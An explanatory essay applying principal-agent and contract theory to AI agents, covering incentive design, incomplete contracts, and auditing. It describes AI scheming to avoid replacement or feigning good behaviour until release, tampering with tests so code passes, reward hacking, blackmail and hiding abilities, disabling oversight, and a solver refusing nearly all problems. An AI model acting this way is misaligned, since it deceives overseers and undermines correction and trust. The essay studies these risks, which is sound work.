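In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. Researchers can make such software respond to payments by adding them to its reward. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which Talgam-Cohen coauthored with Ivanov, Dütting and others, uses this approach to extend contracts to tasks with many steps.

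Each step works like the basic model, except that the principal sees the current situation before offering a contract, and the outcome affects both the payment and the next situation. The AI agent's reward is r(s, a) + b(o), where r(s, a) is its own gain or loss from action a in situation s, and b(o) is the payment for outcome o.

In one of the paper's examples, careful work costs the AI agent 0.8 and produces the good outcome 90% of the time, while careless work costs nothing and produces it 10% of the time. The good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal. In a single step, the cheapest contract that secures careful work pays the agent 1 for the good outcome. The principal then keeps 0.5 on average, compared with about 0.16 if it pays nothing.

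If there is a second step, the principal might threaten to pay nothing for it unless the first goes well. The threat could let the principal pay less for careful work in the first step, but carrying it out would cost the principal money. Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side's plan is the best available from every point onward, so empty threats have no effect.

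Their algorithm finds one by repeatedly holding the principal's contracts fixed to find the AI agent's best response, then holding that response fixed to find the best contracts. The last step of the task settles first because there is no future to consider. Each further round settles at least one earlier step, so a task with T steps needs at most T + 1 rounds. This guarantee assumes exact solutions, which the researchers approximate with neural networks for larger problems.

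They tested the method on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. A player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so the two earn most in total if each leaves the other's coins alone, but selfish players take them anyway. The principal is an outsider who wants the highest total for the smallest payments. Its contracts brought the total close to that of fully cooperative players, with payments of just over 30% of the players' combined earnings. New players, trained from scratch under the same contracts, followed its recommendations in about 80% to 90% of situations. A hand-coded subsidy that paid out the same proportion of earnings everywhere did much worse, because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others.

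The result shows how much it matters to target payments well. It is weaker evidence about moral hazard, because in the version with several players, actions aren't hidden and the principal can base payments on them. It also doesn't show that AI agents want money, since the players respond to payment because the researchers put it in their reward. Sreenivas and Larson's *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) doesn't show this either. In that paper, a simple learning program chooses both a model and how many tokens to use. Its choices end up close to those that contract theory predicts, but its reward is payment minus cost.

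A developer who controls the reward could often put the principal's goal into it directly. Ivanov and colleagues instead consider AI agents with different owners, where no one can set every agent's reward. Payment may well work there, but it works through the owners, who want the money and can train their agents to earn it.

Even an AI agent that learns from payment may not respond as the standard theory predicts. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that favour whichever action has earned the most so far. In one example, a success is worth 1 to the principal. High effort costs the agent 1/2 and always succeeds, while medium effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time. The best fixed contract earns the principal 1/3 a round. The principal can earn more by paying slightly over 2/3 per success for the first half of the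 rounds and nothing afterwards. When payment stops, the agent drops to medium effort, because that action's past earnings still make it look better than doing nothing. The principal averages 5/12 a round, 25% more than under the fixed contract, and the agent's payments roughly equal its effort costs.

In other cases, both sides gain from such a contract. The principal's advantage shrinks if the principal does not know when the relationship will end, and disappears if the agent is a more sophisticated kind of learner. The best contract therefore depends on how the AI agent learns, which an ordinary customer is unlikely to know.

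### Scheming as a principal-agent problem

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply the theory to AI agents whose goals have little to do with money. They focus on scheming, where an AI agent secretly pursues a goal its principal does not share, such as avoiding replacement. They call it moral hazard when the agent is already secretly working against its principal, and adverse selection (the economist's term for a party concealing its type before a deal) when the agent hides its goals until the principal trusts it with more freedom.

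They answer the objection that language models may not be rational by saying that developers train these models to optimise objectives. This fits poorly with their own evidence, which includes models pursuing goals that nobody deliberately gave them. If training can produce such goals, the training objective is a poor guide to the goals an AI agent will pursue, which a principal needs to know before designing an incentive.

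Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen at least specify what the AI agent wants and what the principal can offer. Rauba and colleagues list possible remedies, such as audits, reputation systems and tournaments, but do not work out a mechanism for scheming AI agents. They also acknowledge that "contract" is ill-defined here, and suggest that releasing a model to the public could count as entering one. A developer can grant or withhold release, so it could serve as a reward. But an AI agent that wanted to be released would have a reason to behave well only until its release, which is the adverse selection that Rauba and colleagues describe.

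## What happens when the goal cannot be written into the contract?

The contracts described so far pay for outcomes that someone listed in advance, but such lists leave things out. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield compare a contract with a reward function, the rule that gives a learning system its numerical reward. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. They argue that people can almost never write one, and that AI designers can almost never write a complete reward function either.

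Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. One of their examples is a contract to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday. It does not mention a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Reward functions have similar gaps. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to collect points by circling around the targets without finishing the race.

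Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for incomplete contracts with reasons for faulty rewards:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions are faulty |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every situation | Designers overlook side effects |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | Engineering a fuller reward costs too much |
| A court could not verify some facts | No known technique can teach the system some goals |
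| The parties plan to renegotiate later | Designers plan to revise the reward later |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gaps | Designers expect a third party to fill the gaps |
| One party keeps information to itself | The system may hide information to protect its current reward |

They conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The practical task is then to choose the best reward function available, knowing it will be wrong in some cases.

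The last row is the loosest match, because people do not bargain with a machine over its reward. An AI agent and its designer also share a goal in principle, but the agent acts on the reward the designer wrote. Wherever that reward differs from what people value, a conflict of interest appears. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if it does well by its own reward at people's expense, as the boat did. A strongly strategic system would also rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people. In 2018 they considered such systems speculative. By 2026, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mentioned blackmail and hiding abilities as known behaviors of AI agents.

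### What the payment rules take for granted

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen recommend paying for measured quality, which works only if the principal can say what quality is. Yet they also cite Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield for the point that people struggle to communicate their goals fully to an AI agent. For example, a user in their chapter asks for the best possible app with certain features and doesn't mention cost, though the user certainly doesn't want an unlimited bill. A fixed budget solves this problem, but someone has to notice the omission first.

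Talgam-Cohen's models also take as given a list of the agent's possible actions and the probability of each score under each action. This is reasonable when a provider chooses among a few AI models with known track records, but much less so when an AI agent writes software, because the agent may find a shortcut that nobody listed.

Contract theory has a partial answer. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll studied a principal who knows only some of the actions the agent can take and wants the highest guaranteed payoff, whatever the other actions are. As Dütting and colleagues explain, a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the value it produces, provides that guarantee.

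In the coding example, suppose a pass is worth a dollar to the firm. If the firm pays 10 cents a pass, a 10% share, the provider earns 5 cents a task with the strong model. The provider will switch to an unlisted shortcut only if it earns at least as much that way, so the shortcut must pass at least half the time. The firm therefore keeps at least 45 cents a task on average. If the firm pays 20 cents a pass, the provider earns 13 cents a task with the strong model, so it will switch only to a shortcut that passes at least 65% of the time, and the firm keeps at least 52 cents a task on average.

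Linear contracts also help when the principal doesn't know the probabilities of outcomes. They give the best guarantee when it knows each action's cost and average value but not how the action's outcomes vary. They are also easier to learn by trial and error. Dütting and colleagues report worst-case bounds on how quickly average loss falls as the principal experiments. With ten possible outcomes, those bounds imply that halving the loss takes about eight times as many rounds for linear contracts, and roughly 4,000 times as many if the principal considers every kind of contract.

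All these guarantees are about value, but the firm pays for passed tests. If code can pass the tests and still be worthless, paying a share of the test score does not guarantee the firm any value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's objection is hardest to answer here because it concerns what the firm pays for, which a better payment formula does not change.

Dütting, Talgam-Cohen and their colleagues discuss missing terms in their 2024 survey. They observe that university promotion rules ask for "research independence and leadership" without saying what would count. They refer readers to the economic literature on incomplete contracts, then develop a different idea, the ambiguous contract. In an ambiguous contract, the principal writes several complete payment rules and commits to one without telling the agent which.

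In one of the survey's examples, a job can produce two kinds of good result, each worth 2 to the principal. The agent can spend 1/4 on a narrow approach that yields one particular kind half the time, or 3/4 on thorough work that always yields one of the two kinds with equal probability. To secure thorough work, an ordinary contract has to pay 1 for either kind, which leaves the principal with 1. With an ambiguous contract, the principal can pay 1.5 for only one kind and keep secret which one. An agent that judges each approach by its worst case expects no payment from the narrow one, so it works thoroughly for an average payment of 0.75, and the principal keeps 1.25.

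The advantage of an ambiguous contract disappears if the agent picks its narrow approach by tossing a coin, which software can easily do. The principal has also still foreseen every outcome and set a payment for it, and is only hiding a term that an incomplete contract would lack.

### Effort that nobody measures

When only part of a job is measurable, paying for that part can make the rest worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this point from a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on agents with several tasks. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. A garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need.

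Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers often mistake several tasks for one. A robot sent for coffee also has to avoid hurting the people in the break room. A self-driving car should arrive quickly and also cooperate with other drivers, but speed is much easier to reward. It may then be best to reward speed less strongly than the designer could, or not at all. This gives the coding firm a reason to be careful about paying a high price per pass. A price that makes the provider use the strong model also makes it profitable to neglect anything the tests miss, such as whether another programmer can read the code.

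A natural response is to measure more, and the survey gives a condition under which that can work. It considers people who divide a fixed amount of effort among activities, only some of which the evaluator wants to encourage. Students, for example, can study or cheat. An evaluation can encourage studying only if no combination of other activities does at least as well on every measure with less effort. More measures help if cheating does badly on at least one of them.

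Tampering with the evaluator is the extreme case. Suppose the provider in the coding example can alter the tests for half a cent, after which any code passes. It can match the strong model's pass rate by tampering on 80% of tasks and doing nothing on the rest, at an average cost of 0.4 cents instead of 3. Hermalin and Katz's theorem implies that no payment based on those tests can make the provider run the strong model. A higher payment only makes tampering more profitable. A contract can work only if the firm first secures the tests or finds another measure that tampering doesn't satisfy.

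Another response is to reward the final goal instead of the parts. Economists who study incomplete contracts recommend giving control of an asset to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect its value. If that party is the agent, the principal should sell it the firm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat giving an AI agent the true human utility function as equivalent to such a sale. Since nobody can write that function down, they suggest using rewards that come closer to it. For example, a system that tags photos for a social network could also earn reward for the network's size and advertising revenue, and lose reward for bad press. These broader measures would capture some of the harm from an offensive tag, but they would be noisy because one tag has little effect on a company's revenue.

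Even a designer who knew the user's true values might serve the user better by setting rewards that differ from them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, point out that alignment methods usually penalise a language model for moving far from its original behaviour. In their example, a model gives a left-leaning response to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral response at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. If the designer uses those values as rewards, the share of neutral responses rises only to 23%. With rewards of 3 and 0, the share reaches 69%, and the user's average value rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

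Exaggerating the reward too much encourages the model to exploit its flaws, so Wang and colleagues cap it. They prove that the best capped reward gives the maximum to every response above a certain quality and nothing to those below. This supports the contract analogy in one respect, since a good payment rule also doesn't have to match the principal's values. But their method starts from an estimate of what the user values and does not correct errors in that estimate.

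### Giving the inspector a reason to inspect

If an evaluator can miss things, the principal can add an auditor, but the auditor needs incentives as well. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an AI system that answers questions, the solver, and another that decides whether to check each answer. Misbehaving gains the solver an amount Ω, for example because a confident guess earns more reward than admitting ignorance. An audit that catches it reduces its reward from r_A to r_M. The solver is indifferent between behaving and misbehaving when

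audit rate = Ω/(r_A − r_M).

The auditor earns r_catch for each misbehaving answer it catches, loses r_fp when it audits a good one, and pays r_audit every time. It is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when

share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp).

Both equations hold at the game's equilibrium. If Ω is 1 and the solver's penalty for being caught is 2, the auditor checks half the answers. If the penalty is 10, it checks a tenth. The share of good answers is the same in both cases because the solver's penalty does not appear in the second equation. When r_catch is 4 and the auditor's other two amounts are each 1, that share is 60%. Raising r_catch to 9 increases it to 80%. In this model, a principal who wants better answers should change the auditor's incentives rather than the solver's penalty.

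Committing to a fixed inspection rate can avoid this problem. If the solver loses 10 when caught and a program checks a random 11% of answers regardless of what it expects to find, the solver always does better by behaving. Random inspection under an adaptive contract also depends on commitment. However, a fixed rate costs money even when every answer is good, and it does not ensure that the auditor checks carefully.

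Agarwal and colleagues instead propose a controller that keeps changing the solver's and auditor's rewards during training to hold the two near the best state, with good answers and few audits. This can work because their equilibrium is generally unstable and models adjust only gradually. They tested the controller on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with one copy writing code and another checking it. It reduced hallucinations in the code by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives they tested, and by 32% compared with a fixed reward on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of coding problems. When they trained a solver without an auditor, it learned to decline nearly every problem. By "incentive" they mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, so their results do not depend on an AI agent wanting money.

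### An AI agent more capable than its principal

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw more tentative lessons for strongly strategic AI. One comes from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished the right to decide from the knowledge needed to use it. An agent that expects an informed principal to overrule it has less reason to learn about its surroundings, so a principal can sometimes gain by staying uninformed. Close supervision therefore has a drawback, but staying uninformed would be a poor way to oversee an AI agent that might be scheming.

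Another possible lesson is that an AI agent's willingness to ask for human input might be a sign of alignment. A badly aligned agent loses more from human correction than a well-aligned one, because correction changes more of what it would have done. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise that an agent could exploit this by asking only about decisions on which it already agrees with people. They also suggest that designers may have to compensate a powerful AI agent for accepting a new reward function, much as a company pays a supplier to change an existing contract. The first reward function would then affect how much compensation every later correction required.

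Principal-agent theory may not apply to such systems. Most of its models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take but can't see which one it chooses. These models exclude catastrophes that nobody imagined, so their reassuring results are no evidence that one won't happen. Carroll's theorem allows for unknown actions, but in the standard model the worst outcome is worth zero to the principal. An AI agent that deletes a company's records can do much worse than that. Economists also rarely study principals who reason less well than their agents, and they usually assume that someone can enforce the contract.

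The economist Robin Hanson disagrees. He argues that ordinary employers also fail to foresee much of what their employees might do, and that agency theory exists to describe such relationships. He therefore thinks that people who see AI as radically different should have to show why. He also defends simple models whose conclusions follow directly from their assumptions, pointing out that supply and demand is one of them.

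Hanson's argument is convincing for AI agents about as capable as the people who employ them, as long as courts and competitors can still constrain both. It is less convincing for an AI agent that can disable its own oversight, because the surprises employers have dealt with came from employees who could not do that. The theory still offers a way to estimate how much such a system might gain from work its principal cannot check, but not a way to predict what the system would do with those gains.

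### Borrowing the rules of a community

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal comes from law. They consider a robot that earns reward for moving boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes would walk around it. The worker understands that the contract has implied terms, and that breaking the vase could lead to docked wages, a bad reputation or guilt. Courts and customs fill the gaps the parties left, which makes it reasonable to sign an incomplete contract.

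Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to rely on community norms too, as people do when a contract is incomplete. They think programming in a list of values is as impossible as writing a complete contract. An AI agent would instead have to predict whether the community around it would condemn an action, and count that condemnation against the action. Breaking a vase while delivering boxes of medical equipment to trauma patients may be fine, for example, but it may not be if the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish this from learning an individual's preferences, because norms emerge from the behaviour of a group.

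Language models have made the prediction easier than it was in 2018. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, including Hadfield, observe in their 2025 proposal, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, that models absorb many signals about norms from their training text. Those signals are mostly Western, and norms change. A model trained mainly on text from before the pandemic might treat remote work as unprofessional. An AI agent could also correctly predict that people would object to a shortcut and take it anyway, which again raises the question of how to give it an incentive to follow norms.

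Stańczak and colleagues combine three sources of guidance. Social norms would help models interpret requests in context. Welfare economics would help designers balance the interests of different groups. Law and contracts supply written principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers, and debates in which models argue opposing sides before a human judge. These methods already exist, and the paper reports no experiment showing that the framework improves them.

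Their version of the contract is also strained. In it, a user who types a prompt implicitly offers the model a contract, which the model implicitly accepts or rejects. But the developer set the reward during training, before the user arrived, and so wrote the terms. In Talgam-Cohen's models, the customer writes the terms and pays according to them.

Stańczak and colleagues raise the objection that their own approach, which treats alignment as an incomplete contract, makes the problem look like a designer's lack of information, when much of the disagreement is political. People in schools, hospitals and courts hold conflicting values and revise them through argument. On this view, the gaps in a model's objectives are an opportunity to let those people help decide what the model should do. The objection has little force when a hospital contracts for summaries of medical notes, since the hospital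 and its patients both want accuracy, but much more when the hospital asks an AI system which patients to treat first.
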